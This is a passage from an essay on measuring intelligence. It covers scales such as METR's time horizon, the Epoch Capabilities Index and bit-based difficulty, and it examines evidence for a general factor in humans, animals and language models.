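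A more radical reply is to stop looking for the quantity. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose plotting a system's success against task difficulty, and argue that a hidden quantity called intelligence adds nothing to the shape of that curve. This avoids much of the metaphysics but still requires a scale of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues define a system's generality by how widely its successes spread along that scale, which they calculate using squared distances between difficulties. Replacing each difficulty with its logarithm changes the spreads, possibly enough to reverse a comparison between two systems. The method therefore still needs a reason to treat equal steps on the scale as equal differences in task difficulty.

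### Human working time as a unit

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how many minutes or hours it takes humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs each AI system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks,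 mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the same form as Rasch's, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. But METR also fits the steepness of each system's curve separately, so two curves can cross, and one system may have the longer horizon at 50 per cent reliability but the shorter one at 80 per cent. That cannot happen in the Rasch model, where the more able person has the better chance on every question.

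Time has a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another. But doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily mean doubling the ability, just as a mountain that takes twice as long to climb isn't necessarily twice as high. Human time is also a rough guide to what a machine finds difficult. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If tasks of around that length were equally hard for it, it should have succeeded about half the time on each. But METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

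In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks in the original study took people between one second and 16 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so small decisions by the analysts have more effect on the result. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and those of older models by less.

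By itself, this means only that the test's range is too short, and METR could add longer tasks at considerable expense. Tasks that no human can do are a deeper problem, because the procedure averages successful human times and there are none to average if nobody succeeds. People may also reach their limit well before tasks become strictly impossible. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that there is little reason to think humans reach 50 per cent reliability on long tasks of arbitrary difficulty. If they don't, then people themselves have a finite horizon on a scale measured in human working time.

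James Watt based horsepower on the work of actual horses, but engineers later defined it as a fixed number of watts, so a rocket can produce millions of horsepower although no team of horses could reach orbit. METR could similarly freeze its unit by always using the timings it already has. This would prevent a problem that *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) raises about any human yardstick, which is that the unit shrinks as people get better tools. Even then, there would be no equivalent of the watt for assigning hours to a task that no person has ever finished.

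### Joining benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not need human timings. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, calculates it using the method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no informative benchmark in common, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. But the two can still be compared if each shares benchmarks with models from the years between, much as chess players who have never met can be compared through their results against common opponents.

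The formula is Rasch's with one addition:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4's capability was 1.60, and GPT-5's, in its high setting, was 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31 per cent for GPT-4 and 79 per cent for GPT-5.

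These numbers have neither a natural zero nor a natural unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. Percentage differences between scores depend on these choices, so they don't measure how much more capable one model is than another. GPT-5's score is at least a third higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the original scale (2.65 against 1.97 or 1.81, depending on the version), but 15 per cent higher on the published index.

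It is also doubtful that the index has equal steps in any sense beyond fitting the curve. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. By that line, each extra unit of capability goes with a horizon about 40 times as long. They also found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to multiplying the horizon by about 7.6 each year. This illustrates Chalmers's point about rescaling with real data instead of imaginary machines. Both scales put the models in roughly the same order, and the data do not show which scale has equal steps.

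The index works better than the time horizon on tasks that people fail. It calculates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of AI models, so it could assign a difficulty even to a benchmark on which every human scores zero. Someone must still be able to mark the answers, though, and some model must get a reasonable number of them right. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks because nearly all the scores on them are close to zero.

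The index does not use human timings, but it does depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that if somebody splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, it counts roughly double. Similarly, a strongman contest with two deadlift events would favour the best deadlifters. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that no single number fully describes what a model can do.

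### Difficulty without human scores

Some researchers have tried to define difficulty mathematically instead of from anyone's results. The purest attempt is the Legg–Hutter score, whose definition makes no reference to humans. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle present, with more weight on simpler tasks. A task whose shortest description takes 3 bits (binary digits) has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Genewein and colleagues use the score as the formal basis for their idea of superintelligence.

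However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, and the length of a description depends on the programming language. The score also cannot exceed 1, because performance on each task runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. No system could therefore score ten times as high as one that scored 0.2. Describing a system as "orders of magnitude more intelligent", the phrase that Thorstad examined, would require some other scale.

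*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) offers a version that people can run. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. These are the first letters of the chemical symbols in order, so the next five are M, A, S, P, S. An examiner who starts from the rule knows the answer without solving the problem, much as anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and challenge others to find them. The examiner can therefore set questions harder than any they could solve.

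An item's difficulty is the amount of searching needed to find a hint that leads to the answer, measured in bits. A small language model, the reference machine, reads the sequence and assigns a probability to each hint. A hint with a probability of about one in a million counts for 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million. If the reference machine then needs about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) to work out the continuation, that adds 10 bits, for a total of 30. The difficulty is the lowest total found by searching over hints. Each extra bit means twice as much searching, and zero bits would mean that no search was needed.

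Hernández-Orallo's system generated 151 items and discarded those with inconsistent answers, rival solutions or no hint that worked, which left 51 for the main reference machine, Qwen3-14B. Twelve language models took the test, and they tended to fail more often on items that were harder by this measure (rank correlation −0.79). Even for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate fell below a third at 190 bits, while the hardest item was at 380 bits. The scale therefore extends beyond what current models can reliably solve, though only ten items lie in that region. No people took the test, so the results do not show where the best human would fall on the scale.

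He also checked whether the scale has a true zero. If it does, abilities measured with different reference machines should be proportional, as lengths in feet and metres are. For three reference machines they were, to within the margin of error, with one machine's numbers about 1.46 times another's. But two of the twelve models scored near zero whichever machine set the scale, which helped pull the fitted lines towards the origin. Without those models the results were still consistent with a common zero, though less precisely. Hernández-Orallo presents this as a first check, which seems right. Counting the characters in the rule also predicted which items models would fail nearly as well as the bits did, with a correlation of about −0.7, although the bits did better on the harder half of the items.

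The unit no longer depends on how well people perform, but it still depends on what they have written, because the reference machine learned from human writing. One of his examples is a list of Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The machine needs only a small hint for this list because people often mention the Mediterranean in their writing. A machine trained on another culture's records would need hints of different sizes.

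### Whether minds add

Force can be measured in equal units because forces add, so it matters whether the abilities of separate minds add too. Suppose ten people work separately on a puzzle, each with a 10 per cent chance of solving it, and all of them will recognise the solution if one finds it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. In Rasch's units, the group is 2.8 logits more able than each of its members.

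That figure holds only for that puzzle. If each person has a 50 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, a group of ten succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and is 6.9 logits better than one member. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the group has about a 1 per cent chance and is only 2.3 logits better. If they all fail for the same reason, such as not knowing a fact that the solution requires, the other nine add nothing. By contrast, ten equally strong men on ten ropes can hold ten times as much as one man, whatever the load is.

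Much intellectual work cannot even be divided among people like this. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves with the help of strong young players.

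Psychologists have also measured the intelligence of groups directly. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups of two to five people a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A group's general score correlated only weakly with the average or highest intelligence of its members, and more strongly with how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

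Critics disputed both findings. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, 2017) found that members' IQs accounted for most of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether groups have a general factor. A later meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) supported the factor and again found that how groups worked together was more important than individual skill.

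Neither side found that the members' intelligence adds up to the group's. If Woolley and colleagues are right, the members' abilities are a poor guide to the group's. If Bates and Gupta are right, the group resembles the average of its members, which for two people with IQs of 120 is 120, just as combining two buckets of water at the same temperature leaves the temperature unchanged. This does not prove that intelligence isn't a quantity, since temperature is one. But it rules out the easiest way of showing that intelligence is a quantity, which would be to show that it adds when people are combined.

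It also complicates comparisons between machines and groups. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. One could calculate how many people would match a crane from how much one person can lift, but no similar calculation exists for the experts. A direct test would therefore require having the experts work on the problem for ten years.

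| Property | Force | Intelligence, on the scales so far |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Any two forces have one | Available for chosen tasks, opponents or benchmarks |
| Equal steps | Yes, by adding matching loads | Rasch, Elo and the Epoch index assume a curve that supplies them; bits have them by definition, for one kind of problem |
| True zero | Yes | None for IQ, Elo or the Epoch index; the time horizon has one for time, but not for ability; tentative for bits |
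| What fixes the unit | Mass, length and time | A population (IQ), the role of luck in a contest (Elo), human workers (time horizon), benchmarks (Epoch index) or a reference machine (bits) |
| Use where no human can do the task | Yes | None for IQ or the time horizon; possible for Elo, the Epoch index and bits if someone can check the result |
| Addition | Exact | No general rule |

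## Whether mental abilities rise together in people and animals

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others. Psychologists have found this with vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles about shapes, memory for digits and nearly every other test they have tried. Hardly anyone disputes this pattern, but researchers disagree about its cause. The cause affects whether we should expect the same pattern in minds unlike ours.

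### From Spearman's schools to the SAT

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), reported the pattern in a village school and a boys' preparatory school. In the village, three people graded the children's intelligence, and he tested how finely the children could tell apart similar sounds, lights and weights. All nine correlations between a grading and a sense were positive, averaging 0.38. In the preparatory school, boys with good marks in one subject tended to have good marks in the others, to be more musical, and to be better at telling two nearly identical notes apart.

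Spearman concluded that all these activities depend on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His evidence was weak, because his main correlation, 0.68 between pitch discrimination and school performance, came from 22 boys. That result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.86. He also thought that dissimilar tests share only this general function. Larger studies refuted that idea, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), and modern psychologists add several narrower factors below the general one.

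The SAT provides much larger samples. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between its verbal and mathematical parts. Beard and Marini (2018), in *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades*, observed a correlation of 0.51 among 221,485 students who entered 162 American colleges in 2013. They compared students within each college, and colleges tend to admit people with similar scores, which lowers the correlation. They estimate that it would be 0.73 without that selection, which is close to Alexander's figure. For the redesigned test, Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, report 0.58 observed and 0.78 corrected. Among students at the same college, then, one SAT score accounts for only a quarter to a third of the variation in the other, compared with about half if the correlation were 0.72.

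Shalizi estimates that the general factor, *g*, typically accounts for about a third of all the variation in scores on larger sets of tests, with a usual range from a quarter to two-thirds. Some writers give higher figures because they count only the variation that tests share. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi by the blogger Dalliard, describes a set of 29 tests in which *g* accounted for 59 per cent of the shared variation. The correlations between pairs of those tests ranged from 0.05 to 0.73.

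A third of the variation is enough to rank people only if they are far apart in *g*. Suppose *g* accounts for a third of the variation in each of ten tests, and the tests have nothing else in common. A person whose *g* is one standard deviation higher than another's has a 69 per cent chance of outscoring them on any one test, but only a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so on all ten. If the gap is four standard deviations, the chances are 98 and 79 per cent. This fits Alexander's view that Einstein was clearly smarter than a toddler but not clearly smarter than Beethoven.

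### How factor analysis extracts *g*

Spearman's results for four school subjects are enough to show the method. The upper right half of this table gives the correlations he observed. ("English" covers all the lessons taught in English, including history and geography.)

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| **French** | 0.82 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
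| **English** | 0.77 | 0.70 | – | 0.64 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |

Suppose a boy's mark in each subject equals his level of *g* times a weight for that subject, plus a remainder unrelated to *g* and to the remainders in other subjects. If we measure everything in standard deviations, the correlation between two subjects must equal the product of their weights. The weights for Classics and French should therefore multiply to 0.83, those for Classics and English to 0.78, and those for French and English to 0.67.

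Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels the weights for French and English, leaving the square of the weight for Classics. That square is about 0.97, so the weight is 0.98. Replacing English with mathematics gives a weight of 0.93, and replacing French with mathematics gives 0.92. No single weight fits every correlation exactly. A computer can search for the set of weights that fits best overall, but simple averaging is good enough here. It gives weights of 0.95 for Classics, 0.86 for French, 0.81 for English and 0.77 for mathematics.

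The lower left half of the table gives the products of these weights, which are all within about 0.03 of the correlations Spearman observed. Squaring a subject's weight gives the share of its variation that *g* accounts for. This share ranges from 90 per cent for Classics to 59 per cent for mathematics, and the average of 72 per cent is much higher than in most test batteries.

One factor does not always fit this well. If Classics correlated with French at 0.8 and English with mathematics at 0.8, but every other correlation were 0.1, no set of weights would come close to matching those correlations, and we would need at least two factors. Even when one factor fits, nobody can calculate a boy's *g* exactly, because his four marks depend on five unknowns, his *g* and his four remainders. Psychologists estimate his *g* with a weighted sum of his marks.

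### Four causes that fit the same table

The simplest explanation for the table is a single cause that affects all mental work. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that this cause is the overall speed or efficiency of the brain. A subject's weight would then show how much it depends on that speed or efficiency.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no such cause is necessary. In a hypothetical example, boys have 1,000 small mental abilities that are completely unrelated, so a boy's level of one doesn't help predict his level of any other. Classics uses 900 of them chosen at random, French 740, English 660 and mathematics 590, and a boy's mark in a subject is the sum of his levels of the abilities it uses. French and English share about 488 abilities. The correlation between their marks is that number divided by the square root of 740 × 660, or 0.70, the figure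 in the lower half of the table. The other five pairs also match, within rounding.

In Thomson's model, the total of a boy's 1,000 abilities still behaves like *g*. Each subject's correlation with that total equals its weight in the table (0.95 for Classics, for example). A boy with a high total tends to do well at everything, although the total does not cause anything and no part of his brain corresponds to it.

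In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, reading teaches the child more words, and both make mathematics lessons easier to follow. In a much simplified version, four abilities start at unrelated levels, and each one's final level is its starting level plus a fifth of the sum of the other three final levels. Every pair of abilities then correlates at 0.67, close to the average of 0.72 in Spearman's table. If some abilities helped each other more than others did, the correlations would differ from pair to pair, as Spearman's do.

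Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) proposed a more structured version of Thomson's idea. In their theory, each test requires some specialised processes, such as handling words or shapes, and some executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Very different tests often need the same executive processes, so their scores correlate. Executive processes can also act as a bottleneck, because someone who cannot keep track of the steps in a puzzle will fail it however good they are with shapes.

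All four explanations can account for the correlations, but they imply different effects of improving a mind. If there is a single cause, improving it raises every score. In Thomson's model, one would have to improve hundreds of unrelated abilities separately to raise every score. If abilities help one another grow, improving one gradually raises the rest by smaller amounts. If executive processes are the bottleneck, improving them raises most scores until something else limits them. So the cause of *g* in people matters to anyone who expects a machine to become better at everything at once.

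### Whether psychologists build *g* into their tests

Shalizi argues that *g* adds no information beyond the fact that the tests correlate. If all the tests in a battery correlate positively with each other, one factor must account for more of the variation than any other, and every test will have a positive weight on it. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of positive numbers.

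The theorem does not establish how large the factor will be, so Shalizi generated 1,000 tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests. On average, one factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation, more than *g* usually does in real tests. He also simulated a version of Thomson's model, with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 unrelated abilities. One factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation, and the scores passed a standard check of whether a single factor was enough to explain their correlations.

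The random tables are weaker evidence against *g* than they may seem. The size of the factor mostly reflects the average correlation, and random numbers between 0 and 1 are large on average. If all the tests correlated at 0.3, one factor would account for 30 per cent of the variation, and if they all correlated at 0.03, it would account for 3 per cent. So the size of *g* reflects something about people, but it adds nothing to what the correlations already show. The first of the random tables also failed the single-factor check by a very large margin. The simulation of Thomson's model is harder to dismiss because it passed, although Shalizi admits that it passed too easily, since real intelligence tests fail the check.

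He also argues that the positive correlations result partly from how psychologists design tests. They accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with existing ones, and drop those that don't. In his first random table, dropping one test with a low weight raised the share of variation that the factor described from 56 to 68 per cent.

Dalliard replies with cases in which psychologists tried to avoid *g* and found it anyway. In 1938 Louis Thurstone claimed to have tests of seven independent abilities, but other researchers showed that the abilities correlated, and he later accepted that there might be a general factor above them. Richard Woodcock considered *g* a statistical artefact, yet it accounted for 59 per cent of the shared variation in his own battery of 29 tests. In a Minnesota study, twins and their relatives took three batteries from different publishers, with 42 tests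 in all, and all 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised tasks to study how children's thinking develops, with no interest in ranking them. Researchers gave 27 of these tasks to 150 children and found a general factor with weights from 0.32 to 0.80. The children's scores also correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. (The sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which raises correlations in the same way as testing men and women together raises them for strength.)

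These cases seem to me to refute the claim that test design produces the correlations. Shalizi's essay does not really depend on that claim, since he also writes that almost any battery of mental tests will show positive correlations. But Dalliard's cases do not show that the correlations have a single cause. On his blog Noahpinion (2013), the economist Noah Smith gives an example with two unrelated abilities, X and Y. If every test uses some of each, every pair of tests will correlate positively. A psychologist could discover the two abilities by finding several tests that use only X and several that use only Y. But if such tests are hard to make, psychologists who tried to measure independent abilities would fail in the same way Thurstone and Woodcock did.

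Some of Dalliard's evidence about causes fits Thomson's model as well as it fits a single cause. Researchers found that *g* was statistically the same in all three batteries in the Minnesota study, and Dalliard argues that in Thomson's model different batteries should produce different general factors. That would happen if each battery used a different part of the pool of abilities, but broad batteries would produce largely the same factor. If two batteries each contain 14 tests, and each test uses a random half of the same pool, the batteries' total scores will correlate at about 0.93. Dalliard also reports that *g* at age 11 accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation in British pupils' mathematics exam results five years later, and 18 per cent in art and design. The total of many separate abilities could predict exam results just as well.

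Brain injuries are more informative, because an injury can destroy one ability and leave intact another that normally correlates with it highly. If tests of the two abilities drew on mostly the same small abilities, as Thomson's model implies, damage that lowered one score should usually lower the other. Dalliard borrows Jensen's analogy of two motors that run off one battery. Both slow down as the battery runs low, but either can break by itself. Shalizi thinks such injuries show that the mind consists of specialised parts. These views are compatible, because the motors are specialised parts too. Genetic studies that Dalliard cites also count against Thomson's model, since they find that mostly the same genes influence different mental abilities. But that could also happen if abilities help one another grow, because a gene that improved one ability would indirectly improve the rest.

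In the end Dalliard argues that the cause hardly matters, because we can rank people by height even though height is the sum of the lengths of many bones. I think this is right about ranking, and Thomson's total of 1,000 abilities is the same kind of sum. The analogy is weaker for measurement, because bones are all measured in centimetres and lie end to end, whereas someone has to decide how many words of vocabulary are worth one extra digit of memory. Shalizi is right that the correlations do not show that there is one thing in the brain that could be increased, and the other evidence does not settle whether there is.

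### Whether *g* weakens at the top

In 1927 Spearman reported that mental tests correlate more strongly among less able children than among ordinary ones. He compared this to diminishing returns in economics, and psychologists now call it Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel (1989) found the same pattern in American test data, and a meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling (2017) also supported it. Kovacs and Conway's theory would explain the pattern. On their account, weak executive processes limit nearly all of a person's scores, while people with strong executive processes differ mainly in their specialised abilities.

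The effect is easy to exaggerate, because selecting an able group lowers correlations even if nothing about the abilities changes. That is why the SAT correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.51 within colleges. In Shalizi's random data, two of the tests correlated at 0.24 across all 1,000 simulated people, but at only 0.02 among those who scored above 120 on one of them. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 separate abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations in his studies, mostly of university students, were indistinguishable from zero. Dalliard cites a later reanalysis in which all the correlations became positive after a correction for this selection. Tests that are too easy also lower correlations among able people, because many of them get nearly full marks and their scores no longer reflect differences in ability.

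If the law holds after allowing for all this, *g* is least useful among the most able people, which is where we would need it to extend the scale upwards. If tests correlated at 0.5 on average among ordinary people, someone one standard deviation ahead of another person in *g* would have a 76 per cent chance of outscoring them on any one test. If the average correlation among the most able were 0.25, the same lead would give a 66 per cent chance. At a correlation of zero the chance would be 50 per cent, and knowing who was "more intelligent overall" would not help predict who scored higher on any test.

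That would weaken the single-scale view without setting a limit on performance. People can keep getting better at both mathematics and writing even if, among the best, skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. The law also describes only people, who have limited time to practise. Someone who spends ten years on chess can't spend those years on the violin, so champions would differ even if their general ability were the same. A machine that could learn both at once would not face that trade-off.

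### Kelly's missing ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that minds, including those of animals, can't be ranked on a single scale. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, starts with evolution, which biologists no longer picture as a ladder rising from fish through reptiles and mammals to humans. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors that survived, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly argues that there is no ladder of intelligence either, and he challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

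The point about evolution does not support this conclusion. Shrews and blue whales are also equally evolved, yet we can rank them by weight. The squirrel example shows that humans are not better than squirrels at everything, which rules out a perfect ranking but not a rough one. Kelly also claims that nobody has measured a line through his eight animals, but there could still be one. He partly admits this when he says that animals could have some general intelligence that we have no way to measure.

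He also argues that every mind involves trade-offs, so nothing can be best at everything. If trade-offs were all that mattered, abilities would tend to correlate negatively, because an animal that was good at one thing would be worse at others. But trade-offs apply to a fixed amount of resources, and that amount varies widely between animals. A larger brain can have more room for both memory and planning.

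Researchers have looked for general ability in animals by comparing species and by comparing individuals within a species. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) used a ranking of primates drawn from many published experiments, with the great apes at the top. They found that overall brain size predicted the ranking better than brain size relative to body size did. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed studies comparing individuals and argued that some nonhuman species, including mice, also have a general factor. But when Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) pooled correlations from many animal studies, they found a weak positive average.

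Some of that weakness may come from poor measurement. Researchers can't ask a mouse to try its hardest, and a hungry or frightened animal may do badly at a task it could manage the next day. If animals' scores on repeats of each test correlate at only 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 between two abilities will look like 0.2. Measurement error can therefore hide a strong correlation, but the presence of error isn't evidence that a strong correlation exists.

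The primate ranking is better evidence against Kelly, although it covers only one group of animals. Primates have similar eyes and hands, so an experimenter can give many species the same puzzle box. It is much less clear how to compare an octopus and a parrot fairly. Alexander points to research by Suzana Herculano-Houzel which suggests that ability across species depends largely on the number of neurons. But neuron count is not a simple scale of ability. By Herculano-Houzel's count, an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

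Alexander also says that humans beat chimps, cows and fish at both halves of the SAT. This is true but uninformative, because these animals can't read, and lacking a skill that every written test requires makes all their scores low together. A fairer comparison would use tasks that each animal can attempt, including some at which people might do worse.

Two traits may also correlate differently across species than within one. Larger mammal species tend to live longer, as elephants outlive mice, but larger dogs tend to die younger. So a general factor among people does not imply one across species, and a general factor across primate species would not establish how abilities vary among individual chimps.

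Another problem with extending *g* to a different kind of mind is that factor analysis detects only differences within a sample, so it misses whatever everyone in the sample has in common. Nearly everyone who takes an IQ test has language, for instance, and grew up among people who taught them things. Language and teaching may explain most of the gap between a person and a lizard without contributing anything to *g*. Conversely, people differ in *g* partly because of childhood illness, nutrition and lead exposure, none of which affects a computer program.

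Shalizi teaches factor analysis using data on cars, and the main factor is roughly the size of the car. Bigger cars tend to have more horsepower, weight and seats. This pattern is real and useful to someone choosing a car, but a racing motorcycle can have more horsepower than most cars, although it weighs far less and has one seat.

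## Whether abilities rise together in AI systems

Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on AI systems, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and the correlations tend to be higher than among people. Much of this correlation comes from comparing small, old models with large, new ones. Almost all the evidence also comes from language models trained on similar text.

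### One large factor, and what is left without it

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark's weight on that factor was above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used a different collection of results and found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variation, although two more factors were larger than chance would produce. For people, Shalizi estimates that one factor explains about a third of the variation.

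The share was lower in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later. The first component, Epoch's counterpart of the general factor, captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive.

Epoch then examined the second component, which was barely larger than random data would produce but had a recognisable pattern. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights to benchmarks on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks, and those models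 were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Part of the first component may come from how Epoch handled missing scores. When a model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch estimated one from the scores of the five most similar models, which tends to make models look more consistent across benchmarks than they are.

The size of the first factor also depends heavily on the choice of tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six areas of creative work, and one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation among 83 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. There, one factor fitted the data badly and accounted for only 47 per cent of the variation, while three factors accounted for 77 per cent. One benchmark correlated negatively with related ones because models that readily refuse requests do badly on it and well on the others. Positive correlations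 are therefore not inevitable. They appear when developers' changes to a model improve its results on all the tests at once. However, readiness to refuse is partly a policy that developers choose, so the safety results are weaker evidence about abilities than the other results are.

Analysing answers to individual questions can reveal more structure than total scores do. Kipnis and colleagues built a short test called metabench by selecting informative questions from six older benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reanalysed models' answers to those questions and described three factors, which it labels quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense (judging which everyday events are plausible) and resistance to common misconceptions. It also found the data insufficient to rank the leading models decisively.

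### Two early studies that disagreed

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33 per cent of the variation), reasoning (17 per cent) and language modelling, or predicting the next word of a text (31 per cent). With so few models, the statistical fit was poor. The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could be a more general factor behind all three.

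The study found a possible trade-off between abilities. Developers often give models extra training, called instruction tuning, to make them follow instructions and answer questions. Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). Tuning may not explain these differences, since tuned and untuned models may have differed in other ways too.

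Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies until 591 remained, because a hundred slightly altered versions of one model would otherwise count as a hundred pieces of evidence. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation.

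Ilić and Gignac got that result only after adjusting their model. They had expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, but that model gave impossible values, and a model with a single factor fitted poorly. The version that worked had a general factor, a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and direct links between three pairs of very similar tests.

Burnell and colleagues reported three factors, while Ilić and Gignac reported one main factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict partly to test batteries that were too narrow, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests broad enough for people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) again found one general factor on a newer set of benchmarks, but that factor did not explain all the correlations. Models that did better on one test of advanced knowledge than their general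 level predicted tended to do so on another. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one large factor with several smaller ones below it would fit them all, as it does in people.

### How the choice of models raises the correlations

Mixing men with women, or children of different sizes, raised the correlations between kinds of strength. Samples of language models are more mixed than that. Those in Ilić and Gignac's study ranged from about 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and developers use their count as the measure of a model's size.)

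Pooling small and large models can produce a strong correlation between two tests even when the scores are unrelated among models of similar size. Suppose ten small models average 30 per cent on a history test and a coding test, and ten large models average 80 per cent on both. Within each group, the scores on each test have a standard deviation of five points, and history and coding scores are uncorrelated. Across all 20 models, the two scores would still correlate at 0.96.

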